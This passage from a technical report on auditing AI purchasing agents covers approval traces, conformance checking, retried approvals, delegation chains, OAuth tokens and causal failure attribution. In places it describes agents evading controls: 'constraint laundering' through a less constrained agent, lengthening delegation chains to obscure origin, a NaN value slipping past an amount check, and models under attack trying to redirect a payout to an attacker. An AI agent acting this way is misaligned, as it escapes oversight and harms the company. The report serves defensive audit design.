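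| Phase | Steps | Duration | In the trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the order | 3 | 20 s | Yes |
| First referral, ending in a denial | 2 | 540 s | No |
| Revising the order | 4 | 30 s | Yes |
| Second referral, ending in approval | 2 | 240 s | Yes |
| Placing the order | 1 | 2 s | Yes |

The trace covers four of the five phases, so LPC is 80%. GB is 17% when measured in steps (2 of 12) and 65% when measured in time (540 of 832 seconds). Time is probably the better unit for approvals, because they involve few steps and a lot of waiting.

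As with call coverage, an auditor with only this trace would count four phases out of four and report 100%. Timestamps would reveal an unexplained nine-minute gap between drafting and revising the order, which would be a good reason to ask for the approval system's own log.

### Comparing a recorded sequence with a permitted one

Once the events are in the trace, the auditor can compare their sequence with the one the specification allows. Researchers in process mining, who study business processes through company software logs, call this conformance checking. *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026) defines a conforming run as one in which every required operation took place and no forbidden one did. Taken literally, this definition would pass case B, because the test, the approval and the order all took place, so the comparison also has to check their sequence.

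Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025), in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, describe three groups of techniques. The simplest derives rules from the permitted process and tests each run against them. Their main types of rule suit approvals well:

- A cardinality rule limits how often something happens. One approval allows at most one order.
- A response rule requires one event to follow another. Every referral ends in a ruling or a timeout.
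- An exclusiveness rule allows only one of two events. A request ends in an order or in a denial, never both.

Another technique, token replay, runs the recorded events through a model of the process and notes where a required step is missing. The most advanced technique looks for the permitted sequence that is closest to the recorded one and lines the two up. For case B, the result could be:

| | | | | |
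|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Test | Order | Approval | (nothing) |
| Permitted | Test | (nothing) | Approval | Order |

The test and the approval match, but the order was recorded before the approval instead of after it. This produces two mismatches, one where the order was recorded and one where it was permitted. *Business Process Variant Analysis* (2019) uses a similar example, in which a payment and an approval change places. Its simplest measure of fitness is the number of matching moves divided by the number of all moves, which for case B is 2/4, or 50%. Rehse and colleagues instead divide the cost of the best alignment by the cost of the worst and subtract the result from 1. If each mismatch costs 1, the best alignment costs 2 and the worst, in which nothing matches, costs 6, so fitness is 67%.

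Neither percentage helps much in deciding whether the order broke the rule. A run that missed a notification and added an unnecessary lookup could get the same score as one that sent €62,000 without permission. The alignment isn't unique either, since an algorithm could instead match the order and report the approval as misplaced. The auditor should report the deviation itself and use the scores, if at all, to decide which runs to read first.

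Rehse and colleagues point out that few companies use conformance checking, partly because it needs a model of the permitted process, which may not exist. A specification with declared responses supplies much of that model. *AgentLTL* draws on the same tradition, and its formulas can express all three types of rule listed above.

Asking a language model to read the trace is a less reliable alternative. In *ContractEval*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) planted failures in a set of procedures, including omitted steps, wrong branches, steps out of sequence and extra actions. Language-model judges missed many of them, even with access to the trace. Comparing the expected steps with the observed ones found and located every failure, but only when the researchers supplied both correctly. Results were less dependable when a language model had to extract the steps. Structured event records avoid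 most of that extraction.

### Who approved, and what they saw

Besanson's sample specification requires the record to include the manager's decision but not the manager's identity. It names the group that receives the request, but the auditor can't tell who answered it. Without a name or staff number, nobody can check that the reviewer was a procurement manager or that they weren't approving their own request.

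The record should also preserve what the reviewer saw. If the screen showed the supplier's name and the amount but not the bank account, the manager didn't meaningfully approve that account. The problem is worse if the agent wrote the summary on the screen, because the summary may differ from the call. Sankar and colleagues' guard is a good model because it ties each confirmation to the exact call and the details shown. Industry seems to be adopting similar controls. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports that Microsoft's agent governance toolkit adopted an "action-bound, fail-closed approval protocol" in September 2026, meaning that each approval covers one particular action, which doesn't go ahead if the process fails.

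A trace is more useful if it also records when the reviewer opened the request and when they ruled on it. An approval two seconds after opening is weak evidence that the reviewer read anything, and Besanson warns that overloaded reviewers tend to approve whatever they receive.

### One approval, two orders

Shah and Kathrotia, whose record format counts how often an agent has used each approval, cite an experiment on how often agents try to repeat an approved action. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions and left the outcome of each uncertain in one of four ways. Over 10,152 runs, the agents proposed an equivalent action again 4,036 times, or in 39.8% of runs:

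| What made the outcome uncertain | Runs with a repeated proposal |
|---|---|
| The confirmation never arrived | 58% |
| The call timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| The agent delegated or restarted | 24% |

These figures don't measure how often agents repeat actions in ordinary use, because every run included an uncertain outcome. Trying again is often sensible, but the way companies usually limit permissions makes it dangerous. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an agent has one confirmation to transfer $500. The issuer creates a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement is lost. The agent asks again, and an issuer that only tracks used tokens creates a new one. The agent has then sent $1,000, even though it used each token only once. In the experiment, a baseline of this type rejected every reused token but issued a new one for every repeated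 request. The researchers found the same weakness in four published authorisation systems they tested.

Their solution is to keep a lasting record of each approval, identified by the action and the confirmation rather than by the token. For an approval $\alpha$ that allows $b$ executions, three counts must stay within the limit:

$$N_{\text{issue}}(\alpha) \le b, \qquad N_{\text{admit}}(\alpha) \le b, \qquad N_{\text{effect}}(\alpha) \le b$$

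The approval system records the permissions issued, the harness records the executions it let through, and the purchasing system records the effects in the outside world. An auditor of the purchasing agent can take a count from each. Suppose a manager approved one €62,000 order and the counts are 2, 2 and 1. The company bought only once, perhaps because the purchasing system detected the duplicate, but the harness would still fail the check because it let the order through twice.

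In this design, the record moves from "issued" to "prepared" before the call and to "committed" once the tool returns a receipt. If the system crashes in between, the record stays at "prepared", so the auditor knows that the outcome is unknown. The harness then retries with the same key, and a purchasing system that recognises the key returns the earlier result. Xu and colleagues stopped and restarted processes in 12,000 test schedules and found no duplicate effects when the receiving system recognised the key, but duplicates occurred when it didn't. A company's harness therefore can't guarantee a single purchase on its own if the supplier's website doesn't recognise such keys.

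To count executions, the software must also recognise when two calls are the same action. An agent may write the amount as "62000" and then as "62,000.00 EUR". In a test with 324 pairs of equivalent calls, rules written for each tool cut the share of pairs that went unrecognised from 13.9% to 0.9%. An auditor who counts orders per approval from raw logs will face the same problem.

When a task is delegated to several agents, they can exceed a limit together even if none of them retries. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes two purchasing agents that each have permission to buy one item when the user wanted one in total. Checking each agent separately finds nothing wrong. The survey recommends reserving the purchase for one agent before either acts. It also recommends recording which version of the permission authorised the purchase, so that an auditor can tell whether that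 permission had already been revoked.

### When nobody answers in time

The approval rule denies a large order if no manager rules on it within 10 minutes. How often that happens depends on staffing. Besanson uses a standard queueing model, in which requests arrive at random and review times follow an exponential distribution. With $c$ reviewers who each finish cases at rate $\mu$, and requests arriving at rate $\lambda$, the mean wait before a review starts is

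$$W_q = \frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{c\mu - \lambda}$$

where $P_{\text{wait}}$ is the probability that a request has to wait at all. For two reviewers it equals $2\rho^2/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho = \lambda/(c\mu)$ is the share of their time that is busy. The probability of waiting longer than $t$ is $P_{\text{wait}}\,e^{-(c\mu-\lambda)t}$.

Besanson's simulation has two reviewers who take six minutes per case on average and are busy 42% of the time. The table compares that with the same two reviewers at 90%:

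| | 42% busy | 90% busy |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 8.4 | 18 |
| Requests that have to wait | 25% | 85% |
| Mean wait before review | 77 seconds | 26 minutes |
| Waits of more than 10 minutes | 3.6% | 61% |
| No ruling within 10 minutes, including review time | 26% | 75% |

Besanson judges whether escalation is fast enough by comparing the mean wait with the time allowed. At 42%, the mean wait is 77 seconds, well under the 600 allowed. The comparison leaves out the 3.6% of requests that wait more than 10 minutes and the time taken by the review itself. Under the specification, the clock runs until the manager rules, so about a quarter of large orders would time out. Hiring more managers would help only up to a point, because in this model 19% of reviews take more than 10 minutes once started.

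Real review times probably vary less than an exponential distribution implies, which would lower these figures. The model also keeps requests in the queue after their deadline. Removing them would shorten the queue, so the 90% column is likely too pessimistic.

First-time suppliers are a bigger problem. In the simulation they account for about 7 of the 8.4 requests per hour. The sample specification sends these requests to a separate team with one reviewer, who takes 30 minutes per case and so can handle two an hour. If requests kept arriving at the simulated rate, about five in every seven would eventually time out, even with a limit of four hours.

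Many denials may therefore come from the clock rather than from a manager's judgement, and a record that contains only "denied" doesn't distinguish them. For a denial on timeout, the record should include:

- when the request reached the reviewers, who they were, and when the deadline fell;
- whether anybody opened the request, and when;
- that the deadline caused the denial, and not a ruling;
- that the order did not go out, with the purchasing system's log as evidence;
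- any ruling that arrived late, and what the harness did with it;
- any later attempt at the same order, linked to this one.

If a manager approves the order just as the deadline passes, one part of the system may treat it as approved while another treats it as denied. Xu and colleagues handle a similar problem with revoked permissions by using one ledger to put the revocation and the call in sequence. The call can't start if the revocation comes first, but a call that has already reached "prepared" continues under its existing key. Timeouts and approvals could be sequenced the same way, and an auditor could then check the ledger to see which came first.

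## Who acted, and on whose authority?

In case D, a sub-agent placed a €30,000 order on behalf of an agent that had permission only to read purchasing data. The amount was below the approval threshold. If the supplier was well established and spending was under the cap, the order can pass the checks on coverage, placement and response. Only Besanson's fourth check, on attribution, concerns who acted and with what permission, but the order also passes that check as defined.

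### The roles in a record

Suppose that in case D an office manager asked the main agent for chairs. The main agent chose the supplier and the amount, and the sub-agent sent the order. A full record would fill the six attribution fields like this:

| Field | Content in case D |
|---|---|
| Chain, $\mathbf{P}$ | Office manager, main agent, sub-agent |
| Planner | Main agent |
| Executor | Sub-agent |
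| Tool | The order function of the purchasing system |
| Authority | The permissions that all three held at the time |
| Constraints evaluated | The three purchasing rules, with their outcomes |

If the planner and executor have separate fields, an auditor can find where an order changed. If the main agent decided on €3,000 and the sub-agent sent €30,000, the amount changed between them. Who is responsible for the result is a separate question. A single planner field works poorly when the main agent sets a budget and the sub-agent picks the supplier. Besanson's trace has a separate node for each delegation, so the harness can record the budget in that node and the supplier in the record of the order.

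### Permissions along a chain

The authority field holds the intersection of the permissions along the chain. If $p_0$ is the principal and $p_1$ to $p_k$ are the agents in order, then

$$\text{auth}_k = \bigcap_{i=0}^{k} \text{authority}(p_i)$$

Adding another agent can remove permissions from this set but can't add any:

$$\text{auth}_{k+1} = \text{auth}_k \cap \text{authority}(p_{k+1}) \subseteq \text{auth}_k$$

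*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used login standard, has a similar rule that nobody may delegate more authority than they hold. It also recommends a time limit on each delegation.

Whether a call was authorised depends on the permissions in force when it ran. If somebody revokes the main agent's permissions halfway through a run, every agent below it loses them from that point. An auditor who uses today's list of permissions could clear a call that was unauthorised at the time, or reject one that was authorised.

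The intersection rule can also block ordinary work. Many companies don't let office managers create orders, because they want all purchases to go through a purchasing department. Under the rule, an agent acting for an office manager can't create orders either, even if the purchasing department runs the agent. The company would have to give office managers a narrower permission, such as "have furniture bought, up to €35,000", and count it as part of their authority.

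### Why case D passes

Suppose the office manager and the sub-agent may both read purchasing data and place orders. The intersection is

$$\{\text{read}, \text{order}\} \cap \{\text{read}\} \cap \{\text{read}, \text{order}\} = \{\text{read}\}$$

Besanson's definition requires only that neither the chain nor the intersection be empty. This intersection contains "read", so the order passes, although the main agent had no permission to order anything. It would also pass if the record left the main agent out of the chain. If the chain has any members, the check fails only when they share no permission, which will be rare because almost every agent in a company can read something.

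A better check requires the action itself to be in the intersection:

$$a_i \in \text{auth}_k$$

Here each member's authority is the set of calls it may make. The main agent may not place an order for €30,000, so case D fails.

Besanson's conformance rules require every action to run under the intersected permissions. Case D breaks that rule, but the checker doesn't test for it. The delegation pseudocode doesn't test for it either, because it aborts only when the intersection is empty. In case D it would give the sub-agent the single permission "read" and rely on the purchasing tool to reject the order. The clean result from the 50 simulated runs doesn't show that the rule was followed, because the checker confirmed only that each record had a non-empty chain.

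Shah and Kathrotia use a stricter test. When an agent delegates, their harness records the capabilities the agent passes on and checks that the agent has all of them itself. This check would stop case D before the sub-agent placed any order, provided the sub-agent could use only the capabilities it was given.

The permissions also have to be specific enough. Suppose the office manager may order up to €25,000, the main agent up to €50,000 and the sub-agent up to €100,000. If the record reduces each permission to "order", the intersection is "order" and a €30,000 purchase passes. If the record includes the amounts, the limit for the chain is €25,000 and the purchase fails. If neither the record nor the permission system has kept the amounts, the verdict is undecidable.

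### When several people must agree

When an action has more than one relevant principal, Besanson offers two rules for whose consent it needs. Under "all-of", every relevant principal must have given authority and not withdrawn it, as when a purchase needs a requester, a manager and a budget release from finance. Under "any-of", one is enough, as when any senior clinician can authorise an emergency exception. All-of is the default, and a designer who wants any-of has to declare it and define who qualifies. That default seems right, because using any-of by mistake would let a purchase through without the required consent, whereas using all-of by mistake would only delay it.

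An all-of rule takes the intersection of people's authorities, and an any-of rule takes their union. This works only if each person's authority is written as the set of orders they accept. Companies more often write permissions by job. If the requester may "request", the manager may "approve" and finance may "release budget", the intersection is empty, and under an all-of rule the harness would refuse every purchase.

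Any-of can fail in Besanson's pseudocode, which intersects the combined permissions with those of everyone in the chain, including the original principal. Suppose the original principal is an office manager who may not place a certain order, but either of two other managers may authorise it. The intersection removes the order because the office manager lacks permission, so the other managers' authority has no effect. Elsewhere, the text suggests that the combined permissions should feed into the start of the chain, which would solve the problem if they replaced the original principal's permissions.

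An auditor also cannot check either rule from the attribution fields alone, because the chain starts with one principal. To confirm that all three people agreed, the auditor needs the declared rule, the list of people it covers, and dated consent from each.

### Measuring attribution

Nian and colleagues have two measures of how much of the chain an auditor can recover. For a step $s_i$, let $\rho(s_i)$ be the true chain, listed from the executor back to the principal, and let $\widehat{\rho}(s_i;\mathcal{L})$ be the longest unbroken part of it, starting from the executor, that the record supports. Attribution Completeness (AC) is the share of relevant steps with a fully recovered chain, and Attribution Chain Depth (ACD) is the average length recovered:

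$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{|\{s_i \in \mathcal{S}_{\mathrm{rel}} : |\widehat{\rho}(s_i;\mathcal{L})| = |\rho(s_i)|\}|}{|\mathcal{S}_{\mathrm{rel}}|} \qquad \mathrm{ACD} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}_{\mathrm{rel}}|}\sum_{s_i \in \mathcal{S}_{\mathrm{rel}}} |\widehat{\rho}(s_i;\mathcal{L})|$$

For the six completed purchase orders, we count only people and agents. We assume that the agent placed the unrecorded €48,000 order and that the record of the €30,000 order names only the sub-agent.

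| Order | True chain length | Length recovered |
|---|---|---|
| €62,000 | 2 | 2 |
| €12,000 | 2 | 2 |
| €30,000 | 3 | 1 |
| €48,000 | 2 | 0 |
| €40,000 | 2 | 2 |
| €40,000 | 2 | 2 |

AC is 4/6, or 67%. ACD is 9/6, or 1.5, compared with a true average of 13/6, or about 2.2. ACD means little without the true average, since a company could raise ACD by adding agents to every chain and recording them.

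If the record of the €30,000 order named the sub-agent and the office manager but left out the main agent, the recovered length would still be 1, because the chain breaks after the sub-agent. This strict count is justified in case D because the main agent is the one that lacked permission. Once the record names all three, the order counts as fully attributed under AC even though it was unauthorised, so AC can't replace the permission check.

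Nian and colleagues give no AC figure for a real system, but they say runtime tools usually capture the immediate executor better than the agents above it. Their own interception layer, Aegis, records the executor and the session but not the full chain of delegation. In their example, agent A hands a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log contains B's call but doesn't show that A started the task or that B picked the add-on during the run.

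They also tested how much an auditor could recover without logs. Their method hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, which somebody with the key can use to identify which agent wrote each passage. With four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test with every identifier removed, agent-level attribution was 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. The method could help with a disputed report or email, but a purchase order probably contains too little free text. Knowing who wrote a passage also doesn't establish who asked for it or what they were allowed to do.

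### Shared credentials

An auditor can't use the purchasing system's log to confirm the chain in the trace if every agent logs in through one account, such as "procurement-service", because the log shows the same name beside every order. The harness may have recorded the chain accurately, but nothing outside the harness supports it. The shared account also needs every permission that any of its agents needs, so the purchasing system would accept an order from an agent that should have read-only access.

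According to *AI Identity* (2026), today's standards push developers towards arrangements like this. OAuth 2.0 is the usual way for a person to let one application use their account on another service, through a temporary credential called a token. It assumes that the person is present to consent and delegates to only one application, which doesn't fit an agent that works overnight and calls other agents. Developers who use it unchanged tend either to have the agent reuse the person's token or to give it a fixed key with broad access. The purchasing log would show the office manager placing the order if the agent reused the manager's token, but only that some company software placed it if the agent used a fixed key. *OpenID Connect for Agents* recommends replacing agents' shared secrets with separate cryptographic keys, which would at least give each agent its own name in the log.

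### Tools that use their own permissions

Separate keys don't solve case D, because the sub-agent did have permission to order. The purchasing tool checked the sub-agent's credential but not the main agent's. A tool may also use its own credential, with wider permissions than anyone in the chain has. A program tricked into misusing its own authority is known as a confused deputy, a term from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy.

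Besanson requires tools to apply the intersected permissions of the chain and ignore their own. If a tool uses its own permissions instead, the trace can be misleading, since the authority field would contain the "read" permission that the harness calculated, while the tool used "order". The auditor therefore needs to know which credential the tool presented and what that credential allowed, but the attribution fields have no place for this information.

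Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public source code of two families of agent frameworks, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three limit which tools an agent can call. By default, none of them checks before a call runs whether the values passed to the tool are allowed, although developers can add such a check. An agent with a refund tool could therefore refund any amount to any destination that the underlying account permits.

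To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic used a fixed model output that tried to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change in a mock payment system. A gate called ScopeGate refused the same call because the new account was not on a list of verified accounts. In a related test of 27 models under attack, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action 60% of the time on average, against 19% for 15 leading models. Every run took place in a sandbox and included an attack, so these figures don't show how often such actions occur in ordinary use. They do suggest that relying on the model to stay within its permissions is unwise.

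ScopeGate blocked all 48 handcrafted attempts to bypass it, but an earlier version had a bug. It compared the amount with a ceiling, and an amount of "NaN" ("not a number") passed because any such comparison with NaN is false. An audit script that checks the amount the same way would also accept NaN.

### Summaries and less constrained agents

If the main agent's harness kept only the sub-agent's answer, such as "furniture ordered, €30,000", an auditor couldn't tell whether there was one order or five. Besanson's tree of full records avoids this. Attaching all the records directly to the top of the tree, or merging them into one list by time, would also lose information. If two sub-agents work at once and each starts its own helpers, a merged list could mix up their orders without showing who asked for which.

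Very long delegation chains remain hard to follow even with full records. Besanson notes that someone who controls when an agent delegates could lengthen the chain to obscure who started the task, but offers no complete defence against this. *OpenID Connect for Agents* allows a limit on chain length, which seems a sensible precaution.

An agent can also avoid a rule by giving the work to another agent that isn't subject to it. Besanson calls this constraint laundering. Suppose the main agent must send first-time suppliers for review, but the facilities department's agent has no such rule. The main agent asks the facilities agent to buy €8,000 of shelving from a new supplier. Both agents are allowed to place orders of that size, so even the stronger permission check passes. If the auditor compares the facilities agent's trace with its own specification, the coverage check passes as well.

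To catch this, the auditor has to apply the main agent's constraints to the facilities agent's order. Besanson has each agent inherit the constraints of the agent that called it, so agents further down a chain have narrower permissions and more constraints. An incomplete chain is therefore a problem for coverage as well as attribution, because if the record leaves out the main agent, the auditor has no reason to look for a supplier review.

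### What an OAuth token records

Two features of OAuth-based systems bear directly on these cases. The first is a standard for exchanging one token for another. As Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define it, a service can exchange a token in one of two ways. With impersonation, the new token makes the agent indistinguishable from the user. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token names both. The "sub" field holds the user and the "act" field (for "actor") holds whoever is acting. If the actor received the task from another agent, a second "act" inside the first names that agent, and so on back along the chain. In case D, the token could contain:

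- sub: office manager
- act: sub-agent
  - act: main agent

This chain is almost identical to Besanson's, but the purchasing system has to treat it differently. Under the standard, a service that receives the token must base its decision on the main fields and the current actor, and must treat earlier actors as information only. The purchasing system would therefore have to ignore the main agent's lack of permission, even though the token records that agent's involvement. The server that issues tokens could still prevent the order by limiting the new token to read access. The standard provides a field for such limits but leaves the policy to each company. An order can therefore carry a valid token with a complete chain and still break the intersection rule.

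The two schemes also handle revocation differently. In Besanson's scheme, withdrawing a permission anywhere in the chain removes it for every agent below. Jones and colleagues create no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the office manager's token does not necessarily cancel the sub-agent's. This matters less when tokens expire quickly, and two example tokens in the standard last one minute and one hour. An auditor should compare the time of any revocation with the time of the order. An agent that exchanges its own token twice can also appear twice in the nested names, which would inflate a count of chain depth.

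The other feature is a signed statement from the user. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens that would let outside services verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that the person gave it the necessary permissions. One token identifies the user and another describes the agent. The third, a delegation token signed by the user, refers to the other two and sets out the limits and expiry conditions of the delegation. A supplier receiving an order could then check that the office manager had authorised this agent. With an ordinary exchanged token, the supplier has to trust the server that issued the token.

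South and colleagues separate limits on resources, such as access to the purchasing system, from limits on tasks, such as "buy chairs for the third floor". They recommend relying on resource limits because ordinary software can enforce them exactly. But an agent with access to the purchasing system could buy desks or laptops within its resource limits, and its token would be valid for those orders too.

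They also suggest that a language model translate a user's plain-language instructions into formal permissions, which the user then reviews. Mellafe Zuvic would rule this out, on the grounds that no part of a policy should come from a model's output, even before the agent runs. The stricter position is safer for payments, since people often approve things without reading them, but it would be hard to maintain for an assistant whose tasks change every day. If a company uses a model to draft permissions, the record should include the final version and the name of the person who accepted it.

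Nian and colleagues point out that the delegation tokens cover only the moment of authorisation. That is true of the other credentials here as well:

| Evidence | What it establishes about permission | What it leaves open about the order |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service key | Somebody with the key had access | Which person or agent placed it |
| Impersonation token | The user's rights covered the request | Whether the user or an agent placed it |
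| Token with an "act" field | The issuer let this actor act for this user | Whether earlier agents could have placed it; what the actor bought |
| Delegation token signed by the user | The user gave this agent these limits | Whether the agent kept to the task; how many orders it placed |

To fill the last column, the auditor has to match the token to the call. This is simplest if the harness and the purchasing system both store the token's identifier with the order's amount, supplier and time.

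### Standards work at NIST and the IETF

No agreed standard yet covers the whole chain for AI agents, and the US work described here gives auditors no requirement to test against. NIST, the US federal standards agency, published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), and invited comments until 2 April 2026 on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, and how to prevent them or their users from later denying what they did. According to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference notice, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and a project to demonstrate the technology was still at the planning stage. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments, and NIST accepts further feedback on a rolling basis.

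The proposals at the IETF, the body that publishes the OAuth standards, are more specific, but they are drafts by individual contributors. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent a delegated actor across different kinds of token. A chain can therefore change form or lose information when a task moves from one company's system to another's. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, address the related lack of common rules for preserving and validating the chain from one token exchange to the next. They define six formats, which differ in whether they disclose all or part of the chain and whether they add cryptographic verification. Partial disclosure protects a company's internal arrangements, but an auditor who receives only part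 of a chain can't calculate the intersection.

Sato, in *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes a record format that includes changes to an agent's authority, such as its revocation, in causal order. This would help an auditor establish whether a permission was still in force when an order went out.

A record can identify the principal without revealing their name to everyone. Shah and Kathrotia describe a national system that ties each agent to a verified legal person but splits the information between two public agencies, so an investigator needs a separate legal order for each agency to find out who that person is.

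## What caused the outcome, and who answers for it?

An auditor with a complete authority chain can establish who placed an order and with whose permission, but not why the order was a mistake or who has to correct it. People use "attribution" for all of these questions, although each needs different evidence.

### Execution, causation and answerability

Suppose an office needs 30 desks at €130 each. A stock agent misreads the request as 300. The main agent passes this number to an ordering agent, which places a €39,000 order, too small to need a manager's approval. The confirmation is slow to arrive, so the main agent gives the same order to a second ordering agent, and the purchasing system rejects it as a duplicate. The company now has 270 desks it doesn't need. Under company policy, the facilities director answers for furniture purchases, but is on holiday and has no part in this one.

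- The second ordering agent executed an order call. The call bought nothing, so it didn't cause the surplus, and nobody would ask the agent to answer for it.
- The stock agent's misreading caused the surplus, but the stock agent never placed an order. It is also software, so it can't repay the money or lose its job.
- The facilities director is answerable, without having executed or caused anything.

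An auditor can usually tell from the records who or what carried out an action. Establishing what caused the outcome also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, which no log contains. Who answers for the outcome depends on contracts, job descriptions and the law. Shah and Kathrotia also separate the technical attribution of a failure from legal or organisational responsibility.

### What counts as a cause

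Under the simplest test, counterfactual dependence, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The misreading passes this test, because a correct reading would have led to an order for 30 desks. The first ordering agent's call fails it, because without that call the purchasing system would have accepted the second agent's order. The second result must be wrong, since the first call bought the desks.

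Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual causation" to deal with cases like this. They describe a situation with a model $M$, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others, and background circumstances $u$. In Halpern's later, modified version, $X=x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if both occurred and there is an alternative $x'$, and a set of other variables $W$ with actual values $w$, such that

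$$(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$$

In words, the outcome disappears if we change $X$ while keeping some other facts as they actually were. $X$ must also have no unnecessary parts. In the desk example, we can hold fixed the fact that the purchasing system rejected the second order. If we then remove the first order, there are no desks, so the first order is a cause. No choice of fixed facts makes the second order a cause.

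*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating multi-agent incidents, applies the modified definition to recorded traces. Agents don't behave identically every time, so it replays the run repeatedly. An action counts as a cause only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its effect is above a declared threshold.

Hana Chockler and Halpern (2004) added degrees of responsibility. If $k$ is the smallest number of other facts that have to change before the outcome depends on an event, the event's degree of responsibility is $1/(k+1)$. Suppose three reviewing agents vote on the desk order and two votes are enough to pass it. If they vote 2–1, each vote in favour is decisive, so $k=0$ and its degree is 1. If they vote 3–0, one other vote has to change first, so $k=1$ and each vote's degree is 1/2. The degrees add up to 2 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so a company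 can't use them directly as shares of a bill.

*HANSARD* doesn't use these degrees, because $k$ counts changes to other facts and the modified definition keeps those facts at their actual values. Under that definition, no single vote causes a 3–0 result, but any two votes together do.

### Running the trace again

An auditor can test for a cause by changing one step and running the rest again. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, writes the effect of an event $e_i$ in a run $\tau$ as

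$$\Delta U(e_i) = U(\tau) - U(\tau[e_i \rightarrow \varnothing])$$

where $U$ scores how well the run achieved its goal and $\varnothing$ means that the tester has deleted or neutralised the event. A harmful step has a negative effect, because the run goes better without it.

The result depends on what replaces the step. *CausalFlow* (2026) asks a language model for small corrections to the step and checks whether they change the final outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples the step from the same agent and measures how the outcomes shift. If the stock agent misreads this request nine times out of ten, resampling fixes only one run in ten, so the misreading appears to have a small effect even though a correct reading would have prevented the surplus every time. Correction is therefore better for finding what went wrong, and resampling is better for finding out whether the failure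 was bad luck.

Neither test is easy to run on a real purchase. The auditor needs a test copy of the purchasing system and the supplier register as they were that day, so that the replay does not order more desks. Where no program can rerun the later steps, *CausalFlow* has a model predict them, but a prediction is much weaker evidence than a rerun.

### Finding the decisive error

Counterfactual tests identify too many causes for most purposes. The surplus also depended on the office's request and on the company's decision to use agents. Researchers who study failed runs therefore look for a mistake.

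Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would have turned failure into success. If $C(\tau)$ is the set of decisive errors in a run, each made by an agent $i$ at a step $t$, they choose the earliest:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\in C(\tau)} t$$

This is a convention, and it affects who gets the blame. Suppose the main agent had a seating plan for 30 people and should have noticed the wrong number. Correcting either agent would have prevented the surplus, but the rule selects only the stock agent. A company that wants better safeguards may care more about the main agent's missed chance to catch the error.

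Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous, so some answers from automated methods that are counted as wrong may be reasonable disagreements with the labels.

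The first results were poor. With GPT-4o as the judge, reading the whole log at once found the agent most often, 53.5% of the time, and reading one step at a time found the step most often, 14.2% of the time. Averaged over the same conditions, random guessing would find the agent 20.6% of the time and the step 11.6%, so the best method was hardly better than chance at finding the step.

Methods have improved a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a language model map which earlier steps each step took information from. The model then marks suspicious steps and traces where each problem came from and what later steps did with it. Finally, it picks the step where a correct alternative was available and would have saved the run. DeFA correctly chose step 16 in a run where one agent retrieved a correct table of films at step 12, another overlooked *Demon Slayer*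 in that table at step 16, and the system gave the wrong count at step 19.

They compared DeFA with seven other methods, including ErrorProbe, which works backwards from a visible symptom. They also used 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose creators planted the errors. These are some of the results with one model, GLM-5.2:

| Method | Who&When: agent | Who&When: exact step | Pro: agent | Pro: exact step |
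|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| One step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
| ErrorProbe | 59.8% | 43.5% | 70.8% | 70.3% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Some of the progress since 2025 comes from better models, as the step-by-step method's score rose from 14.2% to 27.2%. This comparison is rough because the two papers weight the runs differently. Showing how errors spread between steps also helps. When Deng and colleagues hid this information but kept the same candidate steps, accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. Every method scores higher on Pro, so planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones.

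Agent accuracy is also easier to achieve than step accuracy. One agent may act many times in a run, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026).

For an audit, 52.7% is good enough to decide which steps to read first but not to establish a cause. On the longest Who&When runs, with 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the right step only 17.2% of the time. Better records might help more than better judges, because DeFA has to infer links that a harness could record directly, as in Shah and Kathrotia's format.

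### One action, several explanations

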